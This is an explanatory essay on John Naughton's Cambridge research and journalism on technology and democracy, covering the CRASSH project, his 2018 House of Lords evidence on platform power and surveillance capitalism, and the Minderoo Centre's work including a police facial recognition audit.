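# John Naughton's Cambridge work on technology and democracy

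## Naughton and the Technology and Democracy project at CRASSH

John Naughton, born in Ballina, Ireland, in 1946, is an engineer, a historian of the internet and technology columnist for the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper. He began as an electrical engineer working on systems modelling and joined the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, as a lecturer in 1972. He became its professor of the public understanding of technology in 2002 and has been emeritus since he retired in 2011. In the 1990s he and two colleagues built the university's first major online course, which at first drew about 12,000 students each time it ran. His books include *A Brief History of the Future*, a history of the internet, and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg* (2012).

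Naughton has combined academic work with journalism for most of his career. He wrote about science for the *New Statesman* in the early 1970s, spent thirteen years as a television critic, first at *The Listener* and then at the *Observer*, and later took on the *Observer*'s technology column. Since 1996 he has also directed the Press Fellowship Programme at Wolfson College, Cambridge, which brings mid-career journalists to the university for a term to research a subject of their own. By the time his Cambridge project on technology and democracy began in the mid-2010s, he had been both an academic and a journalist for about four decades. His column predates the project, which complicates any claim that the research produced the journalism.

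The project was based at CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which hosts interdisciplinary research. Much of the project's work concerned platforms, which are digital services where other people communicate, trade or publish under rules that the owner sets. Platform power is the power that a dominant platform's owner has over users, markets, public debate and politics. Surveillance capitalism is a business model that offers free services in return for the right to exploit users' personal data. In Prospect magazine, Naughton traced both to properties of digital technology. Some of these, such as lock-in to one company's technical standard, tend to leave a market with a single winner. Another is the capacity for comprehensive surveillance, which the state agencies that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 had used and which also made surveillance capitalism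 possible.

### The project and its questions

Naughton led Technology and Democracy with David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge. The two were already directing a sister project, Conspiracy and Democracy (2013–2018), with the historian Sir Richard Evans. Philanthropy funded Technology and Democracy, though CRASSH does not name a donor on the project's page.

CRASSH has given inconsistent lengths for the Technology and Democracy project. In its biography of Naughton, it describes a "two-year" project but dates it 2014–2017. In an announcement for one of the first talks, CRASSH (2015) called it a three-year project, which fits those dates better. The project's public events ran from 12 May 2015 to 24 November 2017.

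The project began with a comparison to printing. People in the mid-2010s were about as far into the internet revolution as the citizens of Mainz were into Gutenberg's in 1477, and they knew as little about where it would lead. Naughton and Runciman then set six questions. They asked whether this was a third industrial revolution, whether digital technology differed from earlier upheavals and was widening inequality, whether automation would displace middle-class workers and how democracies would cope, and what pervasive surveillance by governments and companies meant for democracy. They also asked whether technology was changing faster than society could absorb, and how to close the gap between technical change and the law. CRASSH described the project more sceptically on one of its researchers' staff pages. It said that people living through a new technology have repeatedly thought it unique,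 and that the project would use historical comparison to find out whether "we have been here before".

None of the six questions is directly about the market or political power of companies. Corporations appear only as one of two parties that watch people. Yet corporate power became one of the project's main subjects, and Naughton's first talk was about it.

The two research fellows were Daniel Wilson and Nóra Ní Loideain. Wilson had written on the economist J. A. Hobson and the "machinery question", an older argument about machines and labour. Ní Loideain was a lawyer who studied data retention. Several visiting fellows worked on privacy or secrecy: the social historian David Vincent, the sociologist Christena Nippert-Eng and the political scientist Lawrence Quill. Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who wrote *The Black Box Society*, came for May and June 2017. Charles Arthur, a former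 technology editor of the *Guardian*, held a fellowship as a working journalist. Engineers appeared mostly as speakers, above all Ross Anderson, Cambridge's professor of security engineering.

### Automation and white-collar work

In January 2016 the project held an afternoon symposium on the automation of office and professional jobs. Announcing it in CRASSH's *Technological Displacement of White-Collar Employment* (2016), the organisers argued that the combination of processing power, large datasets, sensors, digital mapping and machine learning had put non-repetitive work within reach of machines. They cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, for an estimate that 47 per cent of 702 American job categories were vulnerable. (Frey and Osborne's figure was in fact a share of total US employment, which they reached by scoring 702 occupations.)

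The organisers said nobody could yet tell whether the forecast was right, but that the possibility deserved attention even if it was less likely than enthusiasts believed, because a viable democracy requires a stable middle class. Their case rests almost entirely on that last premise, which they did not defend. Naughton opened the afternoon and Runciman closed it. In between, Robert Madelin of the European Commission spoke on work after a "tech tsunami", the industrial relations scholar Willy Brown on the degradation of work, Daniel Susskind on what might follow the professions, and the philosopher Gerard de Vries on the roles left for politics and expertise.

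In the abstract of his May lecture, CRASSH's *Humane Automation* (2017), Pasquale attacked the idea, then influential among policymakers, that a machine able to record and imitate a person's work will replace that person. His main complaint was that this was too small an ambition, because it treats people as consumers who want service, when they also want to serve others and find meaning in their work. He used "humane automation" to mean technology that improves workers' skills and opportunities. He said it was already emerging in many fields and thought policymakers and professionals could direct money towards it. The January symposium had presented displacement as a shock for which democracies should prepare, whereas Pasquale saw it as partly a choice.

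Naughton wrote about the same subject in the *Observer*, apparently in the summer of 2017. His blog post *Technology and democracy* includes an extract. He wrote that the coming wave threatens "white-collar" work, and that without a middle class "the prospects for the survival of democracy are poor". The symposium's premise is worded almost identically. He then called the quarrel between historians and prophets fruitless and complained that few of those involved seemed interested in the work people actually do. CRASSH does not list this column among the project's publications, so the connection rests on their close similarity in theme and phrasing.

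### Surveillance and the Investigatory Powers Bill

About a third of the project's 24 listed events dealt with surveillance, privacy or data protection, which the timing helps to explain. On 4 November 2015 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill, which brought together in one statute the British state's scattered powers to intercept communications, collect data and hack devices.

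In *The UK Investigatory Powers Bill*, a November 2015 article for openDemocracy, Ní Loideain welcomed the consolidation, the plan for a single oversight body and the decision to keep local councils away from people's browsing histories. She objected mainly to internet connection records, which show the websites a person has visited but not the individual pages. The bill would have made providers keep everyone's records for twelve months. May had compared them to an itemised phone bill. Ní Loideain replied that a year of such records could reveal a person's health, politics, religion and sex life, and that 46 public authorities, including a food regulator, would have access to communications data of this kind.

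She then went through the evidence for the twelve-month retention period. The government relied mainly on two studies. One examined 6,025 referrals about missing and exploited children over nine months. The other looked at the use of online services by about 600 suspects in serious crime investigations, but the government did not say how long those investigations had lasted. Neither study was relevant to tax assessment or public health, which the bill also allowed as grounds for access. May told Parliament that the period came from a 2014 ruling of the EU's highest court, but the court had asked for objective criteria that limited retention to what was strictly necessary, without endorsing any particular period.

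Ní Loideain also proposed amendments. The bill required an official from outside the investigation to approve access to the data, but exempted authorities too small to spare one. She wanted judicial commissioners to approve access in those cases. She also pointed out that banning companies from disclosing the retention notices they received would prevent the people best placed to report disproportionate demands from telling the new overseers about them.

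CRASSH lists written evidence submitted in the project's name to two parliamentary committees. The evidence to the Joint Committee on the draft bill was published in December 2015, and the evidence to the committee on the revised bill was published in April 2016. On 5 February 2016, the project held a one-day symposium with panels on oversight, connection records, hacking by the state, proportionality and the burdens on companies. Naughton chaired the panel on connection records. The organisers said in CRASSH's *Oversight or Theatre* (2016) that they hoped the discussion would feed into Parliament's scrutiny. The symposium came too late for the Joint Committee, whose report the Lords had ordered to be printed two days earlier.

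In that report, the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016) rejected the comparison with a phone bill, as Ní Loideain had, but disagreed with her on the larger point. It conceded that any fixed period risked being arbitrary, but accepted the police case for twelve months and recommended widening the purposes for which police could consult the records. Many witnesses had criticised the scheme, so the committee's agreement with her about the phone bill is poor evidence of influence. The report of an ad hoc working group on the bill is better evidence of contact, because the committee published the group's findings with its own, according to CRASSH. CRASSH lists both the evidence and the working group's report under Ní Loideain's name, not Naughton's. Naughton's documented part was at the symposium, where he chaired a panel and spoke in the closing session.

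### Corporate power

Naughton's June 2015 talk opened the third strand. In the abstract of *Corporate Power in a Digital World*, Naughton (2015) distinguished the coercive and surveillance power of states from the power of the few companies that had come to dominate the internet, and chose the companies' power as his subject. He asked what that power consists of, how it differs from the power of other companies, such as an oil company or a bank, where it becomes a problem, and whether the laws states use to restrain companies still work. That September the project brought in Dan Schiller, a historian of communications, who argued that the optimism of the 1990s had given way to economic stagnation and to political conflict over who controls the world's information infrastructure.

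The largest treatment was a one-day conference, "The Power Switch", on 31 March 2017. In its announcement, CRASSH (2017) named Alphabet, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which were moving from digital technology into fields such as healthcare and transport. The organisers repeated Naughton's 2015 questions almost unchanged and added two more, asking where corporate responsibility begins and ends in uses of artificial intelligence, and whether a nation state can regulate such companies at all.

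According to *Power Switch* (2017), notes that someone in the audience posted during the conference, Runciman opened the day by calling power a slippery concept. He warned against conflating different kinds, such as a person's power to filter information and other people's power to choose what that person sees. He thought most of the kinds of power on the programme were old, except possibly algorithmic power. The announcement had promised new questions about new corporations, so the project's two leaders were not making quite the same argument.

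Ariel Ezrachi, an Oxford competition lawyer, made the case for the exception. An online seller can see a customer's location, device, route to the site and hesitation before buying, and adjust the price accordingly. The customer sees only the offer the seller chooses to show, and so cannot tell whether the market is competitive. Ezrachi said that people pay the list price or less in a shop, but the base price or more online. He added that phone users depend on two platforms, Apple's and Google's, and that even Facebook needs the two companies' permission to reach them. Ezrachi's argument establishes what sellers can do, but not how many were doing it in 2017, which is hard to measure because of the secrecy he described.

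The project's last event, in November 2017, again considered state and corporate power together. It took its title from *Pax Technica*, in which the Oxford sociologist Philip Howard predicted that a world of networked devices would rest on a pact between governments and large technology firms, with the governments growing weaker. According to the descriptions in Cambridge University's collection of recordings, *Technology and Democracy*, Naughton sat on the geopolitics panel and chaired the security panel. He had already called the book "both fascinating and frustrating" on his blog, where he judged it bold about geopolitics but thought Howard too ready to believe that technology drives history.

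### Journalism inside the project

Naughton had gone to Oxford to interview Howard for *Talking Politics*, the podcast on which Runciman also interviewed four of the "Power Switch" speakers. The project regularly combined seminars and media work in this way. CRASSH lists fourteen of the project's publications under Naughton's name. Five are *Observer* pieces, including essays on Russian hacking in the 2016 American election and on Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, and one is an academic journal article.

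The list is weaker evidence than it looks. CRASSH included Runciman's reviews of biographies of Tony Blair and Margaret Thatcher, which have little to do with digital technology. It seems to have listed much of what the project's two leaders published while the project ran, whether or not the project prompted the work.

The project also examined the press. On 9 March 2017 Arthur chaired a discussion of whether technology journalism had served the public well. CRASSH (2017) questioned whether people were learning enough, and in the right way, about companies able to influence their lives. The panel consisted of Andrew Brown of the *Guardian*, Carole Cadwalladr of the *Observer* and Ingrid Lunden of TechCrunch. The technology writer Wendy Grossman reported on it the next day in *Fans with typewriters* (2017). She likened gadget reviewing to sports writing by people who love the game, and noted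 that none of the panellists was strictly a technology journalist. Hal Hodson asked whether a more adversarial press at the start would have changed the outcome. Grossman doubted it, arguing that companies in a young and growing industry have the money to frustrate every move by a writer with contrary views. Cadwalladr charged that nobody had yet effectively connected technology, capital, influence and power. Naughton had put much the same problem to a Cambridge audience in June 2015.

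One *Observer* essay on the list, "Has the Internet become a failed state?", dates from 27 November 2016. Political scientists call a state failed when its government can no longer enforce the law or protect its people. The essay's question is closest to the last of the project's six, about how the law can catch up with technical change, and it anticipates the question about nation states raised at "The Power Switch" four months later. It fits the surveillance strand less well, because Ní Loideain worried about a state with too much reach online, whereas a failed state has too little. A state can have both problems, since police who can read anyone's browsing history may still be unable to stop a fraudster abroad. The project held an event on cryptography and politics three days before the essay appeared, and one on the new Investigatory Powers Act four days after it. The essay and events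 probably drew on the same reading and conversation, but neither the dates nor the listing shows which influenced the other.

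## The argument about platform power, in print and in Parliament

On 26 June 2018 Naughton gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee, which was inquiring into whether to regulate the internet. He appeared alongside Ewa Luger, who studied the ethics of intelligent systems at the University of Edinburgh and was a consultant researcher to Microsoft. In the committee's transcript, *The Internet* (2018), Naughton cited his recently finished project with Runciman as one of his credentials. Most of his argument had appeared in Prospect that January, and parts of it go back to a 2016 journal article.

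### An open network and its capture

Naughton began by distinguishing the internet from the services that run on it. Many politicians miss the distinction, he said, and perhaps a billion people think that Facebook is the internet. The distinction matters for regulation because most of the harms that worried the peers came from companies using the network, and a law aimed at "the internet" could easily regulate the network instead of those companies.

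The engineers who began designing the network in autumn 1973 could not know what people would eventually want from it, so they adopted two axioms, that nobody should own or control it centrally and that nobody should optimise it for any use then known. The network, switched on in January 1983, only took in packets of data at one edge and tried, without guarantees, to deliver them to another. Anyone who could write software that worked by sending packets could launch a service without asking the people who ran the network, a freedom that later writers called permissionless innovation. It led to the World Wide Web, Skype and Wikipedia. Because, as Naughton put it, "not only good people are ingenious", it also led to a good deal of crime and abuse.

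Naughton called the internet "a global machine for springing surprises". He had already used the phrase in *Why the arrival, not the journey, matters*, the text of his Chatham House talk launching the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. There he said he had coined it for a lay audience, so in this small case his academic work drew on his popular writing.

Naughton's main scholarly contribution to the subject appeared in the journal's first issue. *The evolution of the Internet* (Naughton, 2016) traces the network from a Cold War military experiment to a "general purpose technology", one that changes a whole economy, as steam power and electricity did. He argued that politics, ideology, social habits and economics had shaped the network along with the properties of the technology itself. In the talk he gave the example of Paul Baran, who proposed a prototype of a packet-switched network in the 1960s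 but withdrew the idea because telephone engineers were so hostile. Naughton estimated that this lost the best part of a decade. He told the Lords that the designers of the internet's email protocol mostly knew and trusted one another, so they built in no check that a message came from its supposed sender, and spam followed. He told them he was "a recovering utopian" who had once overlooked all this.

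The talk also listed properties of digital technology that have opposing effects. Low barriers to entry let almost anyone start a service, but network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, tend to leave one winner. An open network therefore does not protect against concentration among the services built on it, and may even speed it up, since a newcomer that becomes popular can reach everyone at once.

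To explain how openness gives way to dominance, Naughton borrowed a historical pattern from the American legal scholar Tim Wu. In *The Master Switch*, Wu studied the telephone, film, broadcast radio and television in the twentieth-century United States. Each technology began as open, chaotic, exciting and hard to use. Then an entrepreneur offered the public a version that simply worked. Theodore Vail of the Bell telephone network, for example, promised customers a dial tone whenever they picked up the receiver and a connection to anyone else on the network in the continental United States. People accepted such offers, and a few companies captured each industry, sometimes with the state's approval. Wu had asked whether the internet would go the same way, and Naughton told the peers that it had. He knew Wu's work well. *Essays, reviews and longer pieces* lists an email exchange between the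 two that the *Observer* published in January 2017, while the project was still running, alongside Naughton's review of a later book by Wu.

Lord Gordon of Strathblane pointed out that several corporations had captured the internet, whereas Wu's story has a single entrepreneur. Naughton agreed and moved on, though the point deserved more discussion. Five large companies with different businesses, which compete with one another in places, are harder to describe as a monopoly than Vail's telephone system was. Four cases from one country are also a thin basis for predicting a fifth. Naughton did not treat the outcome as fixed, however. He said that platforms were bound to appear, but not the particular ones that did, and that the greatest of them, the web, was built as a public good. In Prospect he had dated the decisive shift to 2007, when the iPhone began to move people from open computers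 to phones that manufacturers and network operators tightly control.

### Data as oil

In *Prospect*, Naughton had described Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as fairly conventional businesses that sell goods and services to paying customers. He told the committee that the other two of the five dominant companies, Google and Facebook, practise surveillance capitalism. He took the term from the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff and was using it at the journal's launch. About three years later, in January 2019, the *Observer* published his review of her book on the subject, with an exchange between them.

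At the launch Naughton had also explained how the model arose. Network effects rewarded whichever company grew fastest, and internet users were reluctant to pay for anything, so the quickest way to grow was to charge nothing and sell users' data instead. He added that the industry could not have grown so large without users' consent and laws that made it hard for people to own data about themselves. When the Bishop of Chelmsford asked whether the companies had planned it, Naughton said no. The founders of both had disliked advertising, and took it up when they found no other way to pay for what they wanted to build.

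He suggested that the peers think of Google and Facebook as oil companies that extract data, refine it and sell it "in one way or another". The companies want people to stay online for longer because their income depends on a growing supply of data. They use applied psychology to bring people back, and social pressure also brings them back, especially among teenagers.

The oil comparison fits less well with what the companies sell. An oil company sells its oil, whereas Facebook mostly keeps its data and sells advertisers the chance to reach chosen people, as Naughton said later in the session when he called it "an amazing machine" for targeting messages. The comparison also leaves out what users get in return. In Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Platforms with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen*, an interview about a book Nielsen co-wrote on platforms and publishers, the interviewer quotes the book's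 core argument that platform power is "deeply relational" and rests on an ability to attract users and partners. On that view, a platform's power comes from what it offers the people and publishers who use it. Naughton concedes some of this in his remark about beautifully designed software, but he treats the attraction mainly as a kind of addiction.

His account of privacy was more careful. A person who signs up to Gmail agrees to let Google read their mail, and so trades privacy as if it were a private possession. But when a friend who never agreed to anything replies to that person's email, Google has the friend's words too. Naughton concluded that privacy is partly an environmental good, which one person's bargain can damage for others. If that is right, better consent forms will not solve the problem. Luger had already said that the forms were failing at their purpose, because fewer than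 1 per cent of people read the small print.

The two witnesses differed over smart speakers. Naughton said that all the big companies were "desperate" to put a listening device in people's homes, because the home was the one place they could not yet observe well. The chairman asked whether people in the industry talked about the devices in that way. Luger said she had never heard them do so, and that they talked about efficiency and making more competitive products. Naughton accepted this and called it significant, comparing it to the saying about not watching sausages being made. His reply treats her evidence as support for his own view, since he would expect the industry to be silent about surveillance. But it leaves him without evidence of motive. He had also told the peers earlier that only two of the five companies had a business model built on surveillance, and Amazon, which sold the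 best-known of these speakers, was not one of the two.

He also claimed, wrongly, that nobody had mentioned Facebook's business model when Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress that April. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook sustained a business model in which users did not pay, and Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads."

### Why free services trouble competition law

Lord Gordon asked whether dominance might have advantages. Naughton agreed that it benefits users, because a search engine that nearly everyone uses learns from all their queries and keeps improving. He then explained why the law struggles with such a company. Competition authorities traditionally look for a dominant firm that abuses its position by overcharging its customers, but Google and Facebook charge their users nothing, and the users like what they get. Acting against Google because it has 95 per cent of a market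 could look like "punishing excellence", and he said there was a case for that view.

He had been less accommodating in Prospect. He wrote that American law once treated excessive market share as a problem in itself, and narrowed its focus to prices only from the Reagan years. The argument about excellence also overlooks that the paying customers are advertisers, who bid in fast automated auctions that Google and Facebook design and run, and who cannot see how those auctions work. If anyone was suffering economic harm that existing law could recognise, it was probably the advertisers, so he wanted regulators to start with the auctions.

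Specialists had made the general complaint too. Georgetown Law's *The Architecture of Control* describes an American "consumer welfare standard" that judges harm mainly by higher prices or reduced output, and so often misses harm by companies that earn money from attention and data. It draws on Lina Khan, the legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities. Khan and Naughton both contributed chapters to *Digital Dominance* (Moore and Tambini, 2018), which came out a month before the hearing. Khan's chapter on Amazon appeared under economics and Naughton's, "Platform Power and Responsibility in the Attention Economy", under politics. Naughton has continued to write about the attention economy, the trade in people's limited attention. In *Big tech profited from our attention*, Naughton (2026) traced the idea to a 1971 remark by the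 economist Herbert Simon.

### The 95 theses

Naughton had published several of these claims in much shorter form on 31 October 2017, the 500th anniversary of Martin Luther's challenge to the Catholic Church. His *95 Theses about Technology* was a website of numbered assertions, each of which would eventually link to a short essay and further reading. He addressed it to the "Church of Technopoly", after the critic Neil Postman's word for a society that submits to its technology. He wrote that everyone belongs to this church and tells it things they would not whisper to another person.

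The comparison with Luther was partly about method. Naughton said in *The State of Informed Bewilderment* (2018), a talk for the website Edge, that the idea came to him after he returned from Berlin, where the bookshops were full of Luther. He had also been reading daily about Donald Trump's tweets. Luther and Trump had both understood a new medium sooner than their rivals. Most scholars of Luther's day used the press to print long books in Latin, which tied up a printer's money in expensive paper. Luther wrote in German and saw that printers could fold a single sheet into an eight-page pamphlet and sell it quickly. Naughton had written some fifty newspaper columns a year since 1982, which he compared to putting messages in bottles, and he thought short theses might do better. The comparison was also about Luther's target. Naughton wrote in *Learning from Luther* (2018), the announcement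 of a talk at Wolfson College, that Luther had attacked both the theology and the business model of the Church, and that he himself meant to examine the theology and business model of technology.

Naughton defines a thesis as a clear statement that starts an argument, and the person who posts it need not believe it. Some of the ninety-five were plainly his own views. The Irish Times' *The modern-day Martin Luther challenging the Church of Technopoly* quoted number 11, which likens Google and Facebook to the oil company ExxonMobil and the commodities firm Glencore. He made the same comparison himself before the Lords. The newspaper also gave his reasoning for number 19, "The technical is political". He argued that the industry had never really stood outside society, and that the idea that it did became "positively delusional" once Google and Facebook were influencing elections, intentionally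 or not. He concluded that almost every technical question about the five giants had become a political one that might need legislation.

Another thesis is that technology is the art of arranging the world so that you need not experience it. Naughton based this on watching the Rolling Stones play the Glastonbury festival, where most of the crowd held up their phones, and on visiting Venice, where people photographed themselves in front of St Mark's. It is an observation about manners, and a far weaker argument than thesis 19, since someone filming a concert may be experiencing it perfectly well.

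Thesis number 1, that digital technology differs significantly from other technologies, answers a question that Naughton and Runciman had set for the project. In his Edge talk, Naughton also reused the project's comparison with Mainz in the 1470s, as a mock opinion poll asking townspeople whether printing would undermine the Church or bring about modern science. He said he often used it in lectures. The theses and the project clearly shared material, though that material may have been older than both. Progress on the theses was also slow. Twenty had essays in the first week, but in December 2018 Naughton was still offering Wolfson an interim report.

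### Algorithms and codes of practice

The peers also asked about algorithms, and Naughton's replies are an early statement of his views on AI governance. When Viscount Colville asked whether anyone could design an unbiased algorithm, Naughton likened the question to asking whether anyone could design an unbiased human. Machine-learning systems find patterns in data, and most datasets carry unintended biases. He thought researchers had become much more aware of this, and he was more worried about ministers and executives who knew little about the technology and were dazzled by it. He cited Google's attempt to predict flu outbreaks from search queries, two weeks ahead of the American public health authorities. The system had found a pattern without containing any knowledge of flu, and it failed when a different strain arrived.

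He then proposed that no algorithm should make a decision that affects someone's life chances without "human oversight or a body that can be held responsible". Read literally, the "or" would let a bank refuse loans automatically as long as the bank answered for the refusals. A moment later he went further, saying he could see no justification for machines deciding school places, loans or parole, though he was happy for Google Maps to choose his route to King's Cross.

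Luger also wanted human oversight, but she gave more weight to whether an expert could explain how a system reached its judgment. She would keep any system that nobody could explain out of sensitive uses, but she saw benefits in explainable systems because algorithms predict some things better than people do. She mentioned one that Durham police used to assess whether offenders were high or low risk. An outside academic had advised the force to remove predictors, such as location, that might build prejudice into the results.

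European law already contained something like Naughton's rule. The General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied for a month when he spoke, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. In 2025 Parliament loosened the British version to allow more such decisions, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

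Naughton drew on his other profession, journalism, when he discussed codes of practice. He said that British newspapers have codes of conduct and invited the peers to consider how well these had restrained the tabloids. He argued that a code expresses what people hope an industry will do, but needs enforcement because a company may gain an advantage by ignoring it. Luger had seen the ethical codes of the main computing and engineering bodies make no real difference in practice. When Baroness Kidron raised age checks online, Naughton applied the same reasoning to legislation. He said that Parliament should not pass laws it is not going to enforce, because doing so undermines the law in general.

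### Whether democracies can act

Asked to look five to ten years ahead, Naughton offered what he called a provocative proposition, that "the only regimes that will be able to control these outfits are authoritarian". He said that China's government had no difficulty doing so, whereas democracies had to contend with the rule of law and other complications. He quickly softened the claim, saying that the future depended on whether democratic governments could summon the political will.

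He explained his doubts in the Prospect essay. Theodore Roosevelt could break up the great American trusts because the public was angry about specific things they had done. Anxiety about Google and Facebook was just as real but much vaguer, and politicians would hesitate to take on rich companies with "legions of addicted users". He put more hope in the users, and thought a million people leaving Facebook for a month would hurt it.

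China is an awkward example, however. It blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google withdrew its search engine from the mainland in 2010. Naughton acknowledged in Prospect that China replaced the American companies with state-sponsored alternatives and crushed free speech in the process. That shows a power to exclude companies and command domestic ones, which is different from making Google or Facebook behave better while people keep using them.

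The House of Lords Communications Committee, which heard him, was less pessimistic. In *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), it argued that individual countries "are not powerless", because data protection law can apply according to the location of the person whose data a company uses. The committee noted in its announcement, *It's time to rein in big tech, says Lords committee* (UK Parliament, 2019), that more than a dozen British regulators had some digital remit but none had complete oversight. It wanted an overarching framework built on shared, enforceable principles.

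A footnote in the House of Lords Communications Committee's report links to Naughton's 2016 article, so there is a record of his research reaching Parliament. The committee also insisted that no regulation works without enforcement, and concentrated on services rather than the underlying network, both of which he had urged. But it received over 100 written submissions, and Naughton was one of several people who told it much the same thing. For the point about the internet's different layers, it cited the company Cloudflare and the Internet Society.

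Democracies have since done much more than Naughton expected. The European Union passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof that they have raised prices. Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and in 2024 gave its competition authority power to set conduct rules for dominant digital firms. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that Google could raise the price of search advertisements without fear of losing business. Another federal judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its conduct in advertising technology. These cases support Naughton's advice to look at the advertisers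 and the auctions.

Legal and regulatory action has changed the companies less than the headlines suggest. In September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and two months later another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to break up Meta, Facebook's parent company. The business model has changed even less. Naughton had told the Lords that he would happily pay for Facebook if he could keep his data. Meta began offering Europeans that choice in late 2023, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for not offering people who would not pay an equivalent service that used less of their data. A democratic authority had directly challenged surveillance capitalism, but the fine was small for a company of Meta's size.

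Naughton, writing in Prospect, criticised a German statute that threatened platforms with heavy penalties unless they removed illegal posts within hours, because it left private companies to decide what people may publish. The Online Safety Act is open to the same complaint. It requires platforms to assess and remove illegal material under Ofcom's supervision, which can add to their power even as it regulates them.

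His proposition has therefore failed as a statement about whether democracies can act at all, but it has held up better as a warning about political will. In an *Observer* essay of November 2021, Naughton was still asking whether anyone could rein the companies in. Britain has been even slower to act on AI. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes called for a single AI bill covering every sector (Hansard, 2026). The next speaker, Lord McNally, sits on the successor to the committee that had questioned Naughton eight years earlier.

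## The Minderoo Centre and its work on AI governance

Naughton and Steven Connor, the literary scholar who then directed CRASSH, founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in 2020. The Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, funded it for five years. In a notice that August, CRASSH (2020) called the Centre the first node of a planned international network that would "rebalance power and restore agency" where digital platforms dominate. The Centre began with the view that platforms already had too much power, whereas Naughton and Runciman's earlier project had begun with open questions about technology.

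The University of Cambridge listed five aims for the programme. The first was to counter public ignorance about the effects of technology. This included working with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and the *Economist* to improve journalists' ability to investigate the subject, and examining narratives about AI and technological determinism. The other aims concerned the future of work, the environmental harm caused by digital technology, trust in the industry, and European experiments in using technology to revive democracy.

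The journalism aim suited Naughton, who ran the press fellowships at Wolfson, but it has the fewest documented results of the Centre's aims. The Centre's annual reports for 2021–22 and 2023–24 list many press appearances by staff but no training programme with the three news organisations. The closest equivalent is AI4TRUST, a European consortium of 17 organisations in which Centre researchers helped develop a tool for journalists and policymakers to combat misinformation.

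Gina Neff, a sociologist from the Oxford Internet Institute, became executive director in September 2021, the month the Centre formally launched. In the Centre's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021), she spoke of "asserting the primacy of democratic values over corporate interests" and of campaigning for fundamental change. By March 2022 she had a core team of eight.

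### Naughton's part

Naughton chaired the advisory board, while Neff ran the Centre and its research. His clearest contribution to its output was a short animated film about smartphones, released in autumn 2021. According to the Centre's *Annual report 2021-2022*, he led the team that made it with a creative partner. The film deals with embodied emissions, which come from making a phone rather than using it. The Centre wanted manufacturers to strengthen their environmental commitments instead of persuading customers to upgrade their phones. Naughton later gave a public talk for the Centre on the right to repair, a related issue because phones that owners can mend don't need replacing so soon.

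The annual report also lists an *Observer* essay by Naughton, "Can Big Tech ever be reined in?", among the Centre's media work. His November 2021 blog post announcing the essay, *Is there still time to rein in the tech giants?*, reproduced its opening argument. He wrote that future historians will find it remarkable that western governments "slept peacefully" for a quarter of a century while Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft grew unhindered. These companies recorded what people wrote, bought, searched for and visited, and two of them invented surveillance capitalism. Naughton thought that surveillance capitalism, which extracts records of human behaviour, had come to threaten democracy, much as an older capitalism had plundered the Earth's resources and come to threaten the planet.

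Naughton had told the Lords in 2018 that democracies might prove unable to control these companies, and he now blamed democracies for having hardly tried. That is too harsh, because governments had acted against companies on his own list. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998, and a judge ordered its break-up in 2000, though an appeals court reversed the order. Between 2017 and 2019 the European Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases. Governments had acted against individual abuses, but not against the business model.

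The Centre said that its team's articles and podcasts amplified its research agenda. However, most of this argument is older than the Centre, and Naughton had published much of it in 2017 and 2018. The parallel with environmental damage is closer to his work at the Centre, because the smartphone film came out the same autumn. The film and the essay may share a source in his reading, but the annual report shows only that the Centre counted both as its own work.

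### Police facial recognition

The Centre's staff and visiting fellows wrote its main reports on AI, or helped outside authors write them, and none carries Naughton's name. Their early policy work was about platforms. The parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill approached the Centre to co-host a workshop, held in October 2021, and the Centre followed it with written evidence. By the Centre's own account, the committee adopted many of its recommendations, including clearer definitions of harm and of the regulator's powers.

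In March 2022 Neff, researchers at Oxford and three international organisations, including UNESCO, published a report on AI and women's working lives. It found both challenges and opportunities for women, according to the Centre's annual report. That October the Centre released an audit by Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow. She proposed minimum ethical and legal standards for police use of facial recognition in England and Wales, and turned them into a scorecard that outsiders could apply. The scorecard covered live cameras, searches of recorded images, and officers' use of mobile phones to identify people. She then used it to test three deployments, which Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition* identifies as South Wales Police's trials of 2017 to 2019, the Metropolitan Police's live trials of 2016 to 2019, and a South Wales trial of a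 phone app in 2021 and 2022.

All three failed. The trials were very broad and may have infringed people's privacy. The police had published too little about the ethnicity and other characteristics of the people they arrested for outsiders to tell whether the technology was reinforcing racial profiling. Radiya-Dixit also told Computing, in *Police use of facial recognition not ethical or legal*, that people harmed by the technology lacked robust means of redress. The researchers backed a ban in the Centre's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022).

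One of the three results was unsurprising, because the Court of Appeal had ruled the first South Wales deployment unlawful in 2020. That ruling gives some assurance that the scorecard detects real legal failings. The other results depend more on whether a reader accepts the standards, which Radiya-Dixit drew up herself from existing literature and other material. Two of the trials were also three years old when the Centre's *Audit Scorecard* (2022) appeared, and it acknowledges that police practice had improved since. The complaint about missing data is the hardest to rebut, because the police could have settled it by publishing the figures.

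The government did not ban the technology. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more live facial recognition vans for seven police forces, and in December it opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. The framework could include some of the audit's standards, but it would also give police use a firmer legal basis, the opposite of what the researchers had asked for.

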